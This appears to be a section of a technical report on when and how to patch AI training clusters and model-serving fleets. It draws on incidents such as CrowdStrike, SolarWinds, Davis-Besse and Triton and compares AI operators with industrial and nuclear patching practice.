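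An update can itself cause widespread damage, as one from CrowdStrike, an American security company, did on 19 July 2024. The company sent new detection rules to its Falcon program on Windows computers around the world. The rules referred to 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing value, the program accessed memory it shouldn't have, and because it ran inside the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they started, so staff had to repair them one by one. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

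The update was not strictly a patch, because it didn't fix a vulnerability, but CrowdStrike distributed it quickly for the same reason vendors hurry with patches, to get ahead of attackers. Some customers had chosen to run older versions of Falcon as a precaution, but their computers crashed too because that setting did not apply to detection rules. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of the affected machines first and waited two hours, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases of this kind.

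Upgrades still cause failures. In the commercial newsletter *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) attribute a recent halt in US air traffic to a router upgrade. They predict more failures as AI models write changes faster than people can review them.

Staged installation gives an operator some of the benefit of waiting without leaving every machine unpatched. Unlike the advice to wait, it doesn't depend on somebody else installing the patch first. If everyone waited ten days, nobody would discover the patch's faults in the meantime. Staging is harder on an AI cluster because one training run may need all the servers at once, and stopping the run delays training.

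### When a faster patch does not help

The model assumes that a system is safe as soon as it is patched, but a patch does not remove attackers who got in earlier. Kutscher describes Brickstorm, malicious software for network devices that often survives restarts and standard clean-up. Intruders using it have stayed undetected for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90, so the record of how the intruder got in may be gone. When attackers have used a flaw as a zero-day, an operator therefore has to search for intruders and replace any keys they could have copied, however quickly it installed the patch.

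An incomplete fix causes a similar false sense of safety, as NVIDIA's first repair of its container toolkit did. Microsoft also released an incomplete patch for SharePoint on 8 July 2025. Attackers found a way around it, and Microsoft had to issue stronger patches later that month. Even organisations that installed the first patch on the day it came out were still open to the new attack. An operator can reduce this danger by testing whether a known exploit still works after patching, but this test won't reveal a variant that only the attackers know.

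Fast patching can let attackers in if they control the update channel. In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds. The updates had valid signatures, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. Customers who had put off updating were safe from this attack. Nanos and colleagues warn that attackers could forge signatures without breaking into a vendor if someone found a fast way to break RSA, the encryption method that most software signatures use. They report only rumours of such a discovery.

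Delaying an update protects an operator from malicious code only if somebody discovers the code before the delay ends. In February 2024, someone released a version of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, with a backdoor. About five weeks later, a Microsoft engineer noticed that logins had become slightly slower and found the backdoor while tracing the cause. A six-week delay would have avoided that version, but it would have been too short for SolarWinds, whose first malicious updates went out about nine months before they were discovered.

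An operator can install fixes within days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and wait a few weeks to install routine new versions, since these fix no urgent flaws and may introduce worse problems.

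## Patching a cluster that is running

A common reason for leaving a known flaw unpatched is that the operator can't take the cluster offline. How true this is depends on what the cluster does. In a training run, thousands of servers work on one job and depend on each other, whereas a public service uses many independent copies of a finished model.

### Why one machine can stop a training run

In ordinary training, every accelerator calculates its part of a step, and all of them combine their corrections to the weights before any can begin the next step. On Meta's clusters, a step takes about 20 seconds on average (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). If one server restarts, the others lack its part of the result and have to wait. They can't continue without that server, because the software that carries data between accelerators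 usually fixes the list of participants at the start. The operator has to find a replacement, rebuild the connections and reload the last checkpoint on every machine.

Lao, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *TrainMover* that restarting production jobs on 8,192 GPUs took 6.47 minutes on average. Stopping the job and assigning machines took two of those minutes. Loading the checkpoint, connecting the GPUs and warming up the software took the rest. Connecting the GPUs takes longer on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that it took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.

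Operators also have reasons to freeze driver and library versions during a run. Meta (2024) explains that a new version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs, may require a new driver on every server. A new library may also round results slightly differently. Engineers sometimes test a change by repeating several training steps and comparing the results bit by bit, as Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. Different rounding would make this comparison fail even if the new software worked perfectly.

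Frozen versions also make faults easier to trace. If training goes wrong just after an update, engineers have to find out whether the new software or a failing chip is responsible. At Meta, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions of one recurring job. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days.

These are good reasons to test an update before using it in a run, but weaker reasons to keep the same versions for three months, because the run will be interrupted in that time anyway.

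### Training runs stop anyway

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected and 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change the dataset. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training and needed significant manual intervention only three times.

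The report attributes at least one interruption a day to automated maintenance such as firmware and Linux kernel upgrades. The 47 planned stops are too few to make one a day, so the daily rate probably includes some of the 32 interruptions that Meta classed as unplanned maintenance. Meta upgraded kernels and firmware, two of the hardest layers to patch, during a frontier training run.

Salpekar and colleagues report better, more recent figures for about 32,000 GPUs: 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and 95 to 97 percent effective training time. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day, roughly as many as Llama 3's training run had on half as many GPUs. Maintenance of individual servers caused 42 of the 678 unexpected interruptions. Old firmware can also stop a run. A firmware bug in some storage drives switched them to read-only mode.

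Developers also stop runs on purpose. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts to change code or data at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, making up 17.3 percent of all incidents. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days. The restarts were often worth the interruption, because improved code raised the efficiency of two large runs to 1.25 and 1.58 times its initial level. A security patch brings no such visible gain, which may be partly why it has to wait.

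ByteDance's system halts training immediately for an urgent bug fix. It holds other changes until the next failure, when the job has to restart anyway, or until a deadline such as 24 hours passes. The system keeps the existing containers and replaces only the code inside them. In tests on 2,048 to 16,384 GPUs, this took 46 to 65 seconds, compared with 454 to 768 seconds for requeuing the whole job. A three-month run on 9,600 GPUs reached up to 97 percent effective training time with this system.

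An operator could apply security fixes to training code the same way. The method doesn't cover drivers, kernels or firmware, and it doesn't remove the risk of a bad update. In the same two large runs, engineers resolved 6.9 and 11.2 percent of incidents by reverting to older code.

### What a planned stop costs

Suppose an operator rents 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each and stops them for 2.5 hours, immediately after saving a checkpoint. The stop costs $500,000. Three such stops in a 90-day run take up 7.5 of its 2,160 hours, or 0.35 percent. If an hour on one accelerator is worth more than $2 to the developer, each stop costs more but takes up the same share of the run.

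Saving a run's state just before stopping it to patch the cluster reduces the work lost. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a feature that saves the current results before it ends a job. If a run saved its state only every hour and the operator stopped it at a random moment, the run would lose another half hour of work on average, worth $100,000.

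Failures on a cluster of this size take far more time from training than planned stops do. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure every 18 minutes and need up to ten minutes to recover, leaving only 44 percent of the time for training. At that rate, failures would take up 2.5 hours in every 4.5. Even with their improved method, which cuts recovery time to three minutes, failures would take up 2.5 hours in every 15.

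Operators also have to compare the cost of the stop with the damage it may prevent. If the theft of a model would cost its developer $200 million, about the training cost RAND cites for Gemini Ultra, a $500,000 stop is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of theft by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

The 2.5 hours are an assumption, and several things could extend them. Some servers will fail to restart, and if 0.5 percent of the 12,500 do, the operator will need about 63 replacements. Stopping or starting a large job can also change its power consumption by tens of megawatts almost instantly, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes as a strain on the electricity grid. A faulty patch that kept the whole cluster down for a day would cost $4.8 million, or 1.1 percent of the $432 million run, so the operator should try the patch on a small group of servers first. A developer that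 can pay for the run can afford even that lost day, so "can't" probably means that nobody included the stop in the schedule.

### Patching part of a run at a time

An operator with spare servers may be able to patch without stopping training for hours. Lao and colleagues argue that security patches can't wait for the end of a run that lasts weeks or months. Their system prepares a replacement server in the background while training continues. The replacement runs trial steps on recorded data to warm up its software, and sets up most of its connections in advance. Training then pauses only while the old server transfers its latest state. On 1,024 GPUs, the pause lasted about 20 seconds.

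Many operators already keep spare servers for failures. Alibaba, for example, reserves 6 percent of its GPUs. With 5 percent spare capacity, an operator could patch the spares, swap them in, patch the servers they replaced, and repeat this about 20 times until the whole cluster is patched. If each swap still took 20 seconds on a much larger cluster, training would pause for less than seven minutes in total. That assumption is very uncertain because the 20-second figure was measured on a cluster about a hundredth of the size.

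During such an update, old and new versions have to work together. Meta updates low-level software gradually, so servers in a cluster can differ for a short time, but every server in a job uses the same CUDA library. In a procedure Meta calls "maintenance trains", a small group of servers leaves production, receives all the waiting upgrades and returns, and then the next group follows. The trains stop automatically if too little reserve capacity remains. Meta can run emergency trains for urgent fixes, and it schedules larger stops for upgrades that break compatibility.

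Larger groups mean fewer interruptions for training jobs but require more reserve capacity. Because interruptions are expensive in AI training, Meta worked out group sizes for AI clusters with the teams that use them.

Another approach is to divide the run into groups that can continue without each other. In Salpekar and colleagues' method, only the group with the failed GPU restarts, and it copies the current weights from the others when it returns. They calculate that this would raise effective training time on 100,000 GPUs from 44 to 80 percent. Google has used a similar method in production. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), training continues at about 97 percent of normal speed while the failed part recovers, and each interruption delays training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more.

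*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, loosens the connection further. Each group trains on its own and regularly sends its changes to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for slow or offline groups. In a simulation of failures across 150,000 chips, 16 groups spent 99 percent of their capacity on useful work, compared with 88 percent for a single group that could shrink when chips failed. The researchers also trained real models on a smaller scale and found their quality comparable.

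All three designs are meant for hardware failures, but an operator could use them for patches. If 100,000 accelerators form 16 groups and each group stops in turn for 2.5 hours, the lost computing time still costs $500,000. Training never stops completely, though, and a faulty patch affects only the first group. The disadvantage is that the last group isn't patched until 40 hours after the start.

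### Updating a public service

A public service runs many copies of a model, called replicas. To update one, the operator first drains it, which means the gateway stops sending it new requests and it finishes those it has. The operator then installs the patch, restarts the replica, tests it and lets the gateway send it requests again. If a service has 1,000 replicas and 5 percent spare capacity, the operator can update 50 at a time without customers noticing. At one hour per batch, updating all 1,000 takes 20 hours.

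Without spare capacity, patching each batch of machines makes customers wait or forces the service to reject requests. The operator can update at quiet times, borrow accelerators from research or suspend low-priority work. The operator should know before an urgent patch arrives which of these are possible.

A rolling update also does little to protect the weights until it is complete. All replicas contain the same model, so a thief needs to break into only one. If the gateway distributes requests at random and half the replicas are still vulnerable, an attacker will reach a vulnerable one after two attempts on average. When only 5 percent are still vulnerable, it takes 20 attempts on average, which is easy for an automated attack. The operator therefore has to block the attack at the gateway during those 20 hours, or shut down the vulnerable replicas and accept reduced capacity.

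Agent sessions can delay patching because an AI agent may work on a task for hours, while an ordinary answer takes minutes. If every batch has to wait eight hours for its longest session before the one-hour update, updating the fleet takes 180 hours instead of 20. The operator can avoid this by storing each session's text, files and progress outside the replica, so that another replica can take over and recompute the model's working memory of the conversation from the text. Where the software doesn't support this, the operator needs a rule for how long a session may delay an urgent patch.

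### What each layer requires

How much a patch interrupts depends on where the flaw is:

| Layer | What usually has to stop |
|---|---|
| Application, such as training code or an inference server | The program, for a restart |
| Container | The container, which the operator replaces with a new one |
| Accelerator driver | Every program that uses the server's accelerators |
| Operating system kernel | Nothing for some fixes; the whole server for others |
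| Accelerator firmware | The accelerator or the whole server, often with a power cycle |
| BMC | The BMC itself; the server often keeps running |

Replacing an application or container is quick but usually interrupts the job. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is an exception because it runs when a container starts. An operator can generally update it while existing containers keep running, and the fix protects the server from malicious containers that start later.

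The driver connects the operating system to the accelerators, and the kernel can't replace it while a program is using them. Once no job is running on the server, the operator can unload the old driver and load the new one. In principle this doesn't require a reboot, but rebooting ensures that nothing from the old version remains in memory.

A server may accept new firmware while it is running but keep using the old version until it restarts. Some components need a full power cycle, in which the server loses all power. An inventory that lists the stored version instead of the active one will show the server as patched before the new firmware is active.

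On many server models, the operator can update and restart the BMC while the accelerators keep working, though nobody can control the server remotely for a few minutes. On these servers, the fix for the MegaRAC flaw did not require stopping a training run. Some manufacturers combine BMC updates with other firmware that does require restarting the server.

#### Changing the kernel without a reboot

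Linux has supported live patching since 2015. The operator loads a small module containing a corrected version of the faulty function. The kernel places a jump at the start of the old function, so every new call goes to the corrected one. The kernel switches each running task to the corrected version only when that task is not running the old function, so no task runs a mixture of the two.

Live patching works well for small fixes, such as adding a missing length check. It is much harder if the fix changes how the kernel arranges data in memory, because existing data still has the old arrangement. Linux vendors provide live patches only for certain kernels and for a limited time, and these don't normally cover the accelerator driver, which comes from the chip manufacturer. A live patch exists only in memory, so the operator must also install a fixed kernel on the disk or the flaw will return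 at the next reboot. In a weight enclave, a live patch is new code that needs approval, and an attestation report based on startup measurements may still show the old kernel.

Linux developers are also working on replacing the entire kernel while preserving what runs on it. An older function, kexec, can start a new kernel directly from the old one, without the slow hardware checks of a normal boot, but it loses the contents of memory. Kexec Handover, added in 2025, lets the old kernel pass selected memory to the new one. The Live Update Orchestrator, which followed in Linux 6.19 in early 2026, coordinates this process. A cloud provider could use it to pause customers' virtual machines, replace the kernel and resume them.

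Accelerators are the difficult part, because they read and write memory on their own while the kernel changes. The first version of the orchestrator preserved memory but not such devices. If later versions preserve both, a short pause might be tolerable even in training. Wan and colleagues give a default timeout of about ten minutes for PyTorch's communication software, so the other servers would wait for some time before the job failed, if the network connections survived.

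#### When the cloud provider decides

Customers who rent accelerators typically patch the application, the containers and the driver, while the cloud provider patches the host's kernel, firmware and BMC.

Providers can avoid interrupting ordinary virtual machines through live migration, which copies a running machine's memory to another server and continues there. This generally doesn't work for machines with GPUs, because much of their working state is inside a physical chip assigned to that machine. Google Cloud therefore stops GPU machines for host maintenance and has traditionally given an hour's notice. Microsoft's Azure also excludes its GPU machines from live migration. When planned maintenance needs a restart, it usually lets customers choose the time within a set period.

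An hour's notice is enough to save a checkpoint. Repeated notices are more of a problem. If a provider maintains a customer's 1,000 servers in 50 separate groups, a synchronised job without spare servers stops 50 times instead of once. A customer should therefore negotiate common maintenance times before the run begins. The provider may still insist on an urgent fix, even if the customer believes that the cluster can't go offline.

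### Protecting a system until the patch is installed

Compensating controls let an operator reduce the danger within minutes, even if the next planned stop is two weeks away. Four kinds are particularly useful for AI clusters:

- Closing a port prevents attackers from reaching the vulnerable program. Blocking outside access to Ray's job interface would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers.
- Disabling a feature removes the faulty code from use. For the container flaw of July 2025, NVIDIA told operators who couldn't update immediately how to switch off the vulnerable helper program.
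- Filtering requests stops dangerous input at the gateway. An operator with a vulnerable version of vLLM could reject all requests that contain video.
- Moving work takes sensitive jobs off the vulnerable machines. An operator could give each customer a separate server until it has patched a flaw that lets programs escape from containers.

Each of these four measures has a drawback. Disabling a feature takes it away from customers, and using separate servers leaves some accelerators unused. Closing a port on the management network doesn't stop an attacker who reaches the BMC from the server's own operating system. Filters that look for a known attack are the least reliable of the four, since attackers can often write the same attack differently. A filter that rejects all video is cruder but much harder to get around.

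A compensating control can also stop working without anyone noticing. A colleague may reopen the port to solve another problem, a new gateway may lack the old filter, or a researcher may publish a second way to reach the flaw. The operator should test the control with a known exploit when introducing it and again after any change to the network or software.

The control should have an end date and a named person responsible for it. For a training cluster, the natural end date is the next planned stop. If the operator cancels that stop, someone has to decide again whether the control is good enough. The control should expire early if attackers find a way around it or start using the flaw on similar systems. Without such rules, a measure meant for two weeks can easily last until the end of the run.

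### Slower patches behind an air gap

The controlled import delays patches to an isolated cluster, but isolation also makes successful attacks rarer. In the patch-timing model, isolation that makes patching take five times as long still reduces the risk from a flaw if it cuts the rate of successful attacks by more than a factor of five.

Isolation probably passes this test easily for a flaw in a login page or job interface, because attackers must first get into the building or infect something that staff will import. It may fail for a flaw in software that reads imported files, such as a video decoder or a program that loads models, because the malicious file enters the cluster with the ordinary training data. In that case, the air gap only delays the patch.

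Unlike a connected operator, an isolated operator should therefore first fix flaws in programs that process imported material, even if their published severity scores are lower. Many flaws in network services can wait for the next planned stop. The import stations need the fastest patching because everything that enters the cluster passes through them.

Operators can also avoid much of the extra delay. They can import patches every day instead of collecting them for a month, keep a few servers inside the cluster for testing, and agree in advance who can approve an urgent import at night. If the import takes two days and the wait for a maintenance period takes 30, the maintenance schedule causes more of the delay than the air gap does.

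How long isolated AI clusters delay patches in practice remains unclear, because the figures from Verizon and Qualys describe organisations in general. The argument for accepting slower patches is strongest for clusters that import little and have few users. It is weak for a cluster that takes in new web pages, code and models every day, even if that cluster is physically disconnected from the internet.

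### The gap in AI security standards

The main new documents on AI infrastructure offer little help with these decisions. NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, has no section on patch management and doesn't explain how to update firmware on a running cluster. It mentions that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation is much shorter than in 2018, but gives the decrease as "more than 1,000" without a unit.

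To handle hardware failures, Guo and Tomlinson recommend redundant hardware, checkpoints and methods that recompute only the part of a training step lost when a server fails. A cluster built this way could also release servers for patching with little disruption, but they don't make this connection in the draft.

Patching is also missing from the overview of protections in the SL5 Standard, whose first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. That doesn't mean a developer could meet SL5 with unpatched servers, because Thiergart and colleagues state that most controls from existing high-security standards are also necessary. They plan to specify in later versions how those controls apply. NIST's general catalogue, which the standard builds on, has a flaw remediation control that requires organisations to test updates and install them within a period they set themselves. Neither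 SP 800-239 nor the SL5 Standard appears to have a newer version that deals with patching.

If general rules let an organisation set its own patching period, it can choose one as long as its training run. A standard for AI clusters could instead require developers to reserve time for a minimum number of planned stops in each run, keep enough spare servers for a rolling update, and set a maximum patch latency for each layer. Three stops of 2.5 hours each would be a modest starting point, since Meta's Llama 3 run had 47 planned interruptions in 54 days.

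## Lessons from industrial and nuclear control systems

Power companies, refineries and factories had machines they couldn't easily stop for patching long before AI clusters existed. Their operational technology (OT) opens valves, regulates turbines and shuts down reactors. Operators often leave known flaws unpatched for months, for reasons that an AI developer in the middle of a training run might also claim.

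### Why industrial operators patch slowly

A faulty patch on a controller that regulates boiler pressure could injure people, while one on an office computer usually wastes only a few hours. Engineers therefore want to test patches first on a copy of the system with the same controllers and software versions. TXOne Networks' *OT Patch Management Playbook* (2024) reports that no organisation in its survey skipped this testing entirely. TXOne sells industrial security products, but the finding fits how engineers generally describe their work.

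Certification also delays patching. The supplier of a control system guarantees that it works with particular versions of Windows and other software. If an operator installs Microsoft's patch before the supplier has approved it, the operator may lose technical support or find that the control software no longer starts.

Some patches also require stopping the industrial process. US reactors typically shut down for refuelling every 18 to 24 months, and a refinery may run for several years between major overhauls.

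Control equipment often stays in use for 15 years or more, which can be longer than anyone maintains its software. Patches may not exist even for newer equipment. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reports that a quarter of the security advisories it examined in 2025 offered neither a patch nor another way to reduce the risk.

### What the rules require

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82, 2023) treats patching as a trade-off between security, uptime and safety. It recommends several layers of protection and careful management of every change, rather than the quick patch-and-restart routine used for office computers. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026 with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*.

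IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for industrial security, divides a plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. For example, a factory could put its controllers in one zone and its office computers in another, with a single monitored link between them. The operator chooses a target level of protection for each zone, from SL 1 to SL 4. RAND's security levels for model weights use the same abbreviation, but the two scales are not equivalent.

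The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding security rules for the power grid. NERC's *CIP-007-6* gives power companies two periods of 35 days for patches to their more important control systems:

1. At least every 35 days, the company checks which newly released patches apply to its equipment.
2. Within 35 days of finishing that check, it installs each applicable patch or writes a dated plan to reduce the danger in another way.

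A patch released just after one check can therefore wait almost 70 days before the company has to act on it. If the company follows the control system's supplier instead of Microsoft, that period starts only when the supplier approves the patch.

The plan has no maximum duration. NERC explains that changes carry their own risk and accepts a deadline such as "at next scheduled outage of at least two days duration". If that outage is a year away, the company can leave the patch uninstalled for about 14 months and still comply. But it must carry out the plan on time unless a designated senior manager or their delegate approves an extension.

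An article on Energy Central criticises the rule for ignoring how dangerous each flaw is. A company has to deal with a nearly harmless flaw even if its staff could use the time better elsewhere. The rule is also too lenient on flaws that attackers are already using, because they get the same two periods. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 avoids both problems by setting deadlines according to risk.

FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), an order from the federal energy regulator, approved revised grid standards in March, including NERC's *CIP-007-7*. This standard keeps both 35-day periods and extends them to hardware that runs several virtual machines. It also prohibits sharing processors or memory between important control systems and less important ones. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), the revised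 standards take effect in 2028.

NERC's standard exempts systems that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, first published in 2010, describes an approach that the commission accepts for meeting its security rules. The guide sorts a plant's computers into five levels, from publicly accessible systems at level 0 to the most critical ones at level 4. Data may flow from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back. Plants can enforce this with data diodes. An engineer in an office can then read a reactor's temperature but can't send the reactor a command.

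### Four incidents

#### Davis-Besse, 2003

In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The company's firewall would have blocked it, but the worm entered the corporate network through a contractor's data line that bypassed the firewall. From there it spread to the plant network and infected an unpatched Windows server. Its traffic overloaded the network and disabled a display of the reactor's most important safety readings for almost five hours.

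The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and operators had an older analogue backup that the worm couldn't affect. Microsoft had released the patch six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers didn't know about it. The firewall failed to protect the plant because nobody had made sure all outside connections went through it.

#### Hatch, 2008

In March 2008 an engineer accidentally triggered a reactor shutdown at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia by installing an update on a business computer. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system, and the update was supposed to synchronise the data on both. When the computer restarted, it reset the control system's data as well. The safety systems reacted to the missing readings as they would to a drop in cooling water and shut down the reactor, which stayed offline for 48 hours.

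The engineer had not known that the synchronisation worked in both directions. Testing the update on a separate computer would probably not have revealed the problem, because the damage depended on the connection between the two systems. Operators therefore need to consider what a computer is connected to, as well as what it does, when they assess an update. A one-way link would have let the business computer read the data without being able to reset it.

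#### Triton, 2017

Many dangerous plants have a safety system that is separate from the ordinary controls and stops the process if the temperature or pressure gets too high. In 2017, attackers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia moved from the office network to the workstation that engineers used to program the plant's safety system. They installed malware, later called Triton, that could have let them change or disable the emergency shutdown.

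The safety controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the programming position. When the plant shut down in June, staff attributed it to a technical fault. In August, a fault during the attack made some controllers shut down the plant, and investigators found the malware. The safety system was not independent even though it was separate equipment, because attackers could reach it over the same networks as everything else.

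Staff at other plants also struggle to tell attacks from faults. Dragos reports that 30 percent of the incidents it investigated began with an unexplained operational problem, and that 82 percent of organisations have no clear criteria for when such a problem should lead to a security investigation.

#### WannaCry, 2017

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry worm later exploited. A group called the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit a month later, and the worm began to spread on 12 May, 59 days after the patch came out. It infected more than 200,000 computers, stopped production at Renault and Nissan factories, and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The virus that hit TSMC in 2018 was a variant of WannaCry, so some factory machines were still vulnerable almost 17 months after the patch came out.

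A power company that used both of NERC's 35-day periods in full could have been unpatched when WannaCry arrived. It could still have been safe if it had blocked the Windows file-sharing service that the worm used to spread. Britain's National Audit Office similarly concluded that well-managed firewalls could have protected the hospitals even without the patch.

### How quickly industrial operators patch

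These incidents became well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how common slow patching is. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 100,000 industrial devices reachable from the internet and found that fewer than 30 percent moved to a fixed version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. By comparison, organisations in Qualys's data had closed 65 percent of instances 28 days after CISA listed a flaw. The two figures measure different things, and owners who connect a controller directly to the internet may be unusually careless, but the difference is large.

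Mature industrial operators no longer try to patch everything every month, according to Dean Parsons, who writes for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They choose updates by risk and install them during planned engineering maintenance.

Dragos sorts industrial flaws in this way, using the labels "now", "next" and "never". Its shares for 2025 are:

| Category | Share of flaws | What Dragos recommends |
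|---|---|---|
| Now | 2–3% | Act immediately |
| Next | 71% | Use compensating controls or patch at the next maintenance |
| Never | 27% | Don't spend effort on a repair; watch for signs of attack |

Dragos (2026) gives the "now" share as 2 percent in its press release and 3 percent on its website. Dragos' *OT Vulnerability Management* considers a flaw urgent if attackers already use it, if they can reach the affected system, or if that system gives them influence over many others, as an engineering workstation does. The same article puts the share of flaws under active attack at about 4 percent, which is more than the whole "now" category. Dragos recommends treating exploited flaws as immediate priorities, but that rule alone can't explain the categories.

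The "next" group is safe to leave only if the compensating controls work, and they often don't. Dragos found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81 percent of its assessments. Equipment at the boundary needs especially fast patching. Dragos (2026) notes in a briefing for manufacturers that a group it calls Sylvanite exploited flaws in Ivanti's remote access products within 48 hours of their disclosure. Even daily patching might have been too slow to protect some of Sylvanite's victims.

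The definitions of these categories would also cause problems for an AI developer that copied them. Dragos describes "next" flaws as ones that attackers can exploit over a network with no direct operational impact. A flaw that lets a thief copy model weights fits this description, because the model keeps running as before. A factory can usually leave such a flaw until the next maintenance, but for a developer of closed models it may be the most urgent kind.

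### The argument for copying industrial practice

The argument from analogy has three premises about similarities and a fourth that connects them to the conclusion:

1. Control systems and AI clusters both run continuously, and stopping them is expensive.
2. Both kinds of operator have reason to fear a bad update as well as an attack.
3. Both use isolation to make attacks less likely while a flaw is open.
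4. Two systems that are alike in these ways should follow the same patching practice.

Therefore AI developers may patch as slowly as industrial operators do.

A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months without stopping, whereas Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted every 2.8 hours on average. A training cluster's software also changes constantly. ByteDance's engineers regularly restarted jobs to change code or data, so their clusters had no fixed configuration for a supplier to certify. A developer that already restarts runs to install faster code should be able to restart them for security fixes too.

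Bad updates worry AI developers too, but developers can usually undo the damage. If an update corrupts a training run, engineers can restore a checkpoint from before the update and repeat the lost work. If an update breaks one replica of a public service, the gateway can send requests to the others. A stopped training run doesn't injure anyone, whereas an explosion at a chemical plant can injure people and can't be undone.

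AI clusters and control systems can both be isolated, but a forgotten connection can easily defeat that isolation, as it did at Davis-Besse. AI clusters also tend to import much more than control systems do. A turbine controller may need no new software for months, while a research cluster may receive new code and data every day.

The fourth premise fails mainly because power companies and AI developers stand to lose different things. A power company can recover from an attack by rebuilding its computers from backups and restoring the electricity, but if a developer's weights are stolen, the thief will still have the model even after the developer rebuilds every server. This difference changes when it makes sense to install a patch, as an example with invented numbers shows.

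In the earlier example of an isolated system, where a bad patch and a successful attack did equal harm, the best choice was to wait about 12 days. Suppose instead that a bad patch costs one day of work on 100,000 accelerators, or $4.8 million, and that a successful attack means the theft of a $200 million model. Waiting one day still lowers the chance of disruption by 1.8 percentage points, which saves an expected $86,400, but the 0.2 percent chance of a successful attack adds $400,000 in expected losses from theft. The operator should install the patch immediately, even on the isolated system. Waiting would make sense only if isolation reduced the chance of theft below about one in 2,300 per day.

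The result depends on the value of the secret. A developer that plans to publish its weights has little to lose from their theft, so the comparison with a factory is closer. It still has to protect the model against tampering.

The same difference affects how to respond to an intruder. NERC allows a power company to leave malware in place temporarily if removing it could disrupt the system, provided that staff reduce the threat, for example by monitoring it closely and cutting off its communication with other systems. This can be sensible for a power plant in a heatwave. But on a server that holds readable weights, one overlooked connection could allow the weights to be stolen, so the operator should disconnect the server even if this stops the run.

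### What AI developers should copy

The argument doesn't justify slow patching, but many of the measures industrial operators use to cope with it would also help AI developers. Most of these measures depend on an inventory of equipment. Davis-Besse's engineers could not install a patch they did not know about, and the company relied on its firewall without accounting for the contractor's line. An AI developer's inventory should therefore cover connections and the people responsible for them, as well as servers, BMCs and software versions.

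The industrial practice of dividing a network into zones also works for AI clusters. The weight enclaves in the SL5 Standard are zones in the sense of IEC 62443, and their limited links are conduits. The rule against sharing processors and memory in the new version of NERC's standards would suit AI clusters, since flaws like those in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit let one customer's program reach another's data on the same server.

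Nuclear plants use one-way links that let data out and keep commands from coming in, because their main concern is sabotage. AI developers can't simply copy that direction, because an outward link from a weight enclave also needs an egress limit, which a reactor's temperature readings don't require.

Independent shutdown systems are useful when other protection has failed. Dagens PS's *Microsofts vd* (2026) reports that a built-in protective mechanism prevented serious consequences when attackers tried to disrupt a heating plant in western Sweden in spring 2025. Similarly, an AI cluster's outgoing connection could have a hardware counter that physically disconnects the cable when too much data has left. The Triton attackers could reach the safety controllers over the network, so nobody should be able to reprogram this counter remotely. If it has a key switch, an alarm should sound when someone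 leaves the switch in the wrong position.

Operators must also be able to work without their usual computers. When attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within a few hours. Dragos advises companies to prepare for manual operation and keep tested offline backups. An AI developer could rehearse restoring a checkpoint from an offline copy, approving a key release while the login system is down, and running the cooling from local control panels. Dragos puts industrial recovery times at one to three weeks. At $4.8 million a day, a similar outage on the example cluster would cost between $34 million and $101 million, so regular rehearsals would be worthwhile if they shortened it by even a day.

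Planned outages may be the easiest practice to adopt. Power companies schedule them well in advance so that everyone who depends on the plant can prepare. An AI developer can announce the planned stops in a training run the same way. NERC's dated plans would also be useful for flaws that have to wait until the next stop, especially the rule that a senior manager or delegate must approve any extension. Rosemond, in *Security Patch Management*, recommends automatic reminders so that power companies don't miss the dates in their plans.

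The 35-day periods are too slow for a flaw that attackers can exploit within two days, and patch cycles of a year or more are worse. Industrial operators accept the longer cycles because of rare shutdowns, certification and old equipment. Most of these reasons don't apply to accelerators, which developers usually replace after several years, while the manufacturer still supports them.

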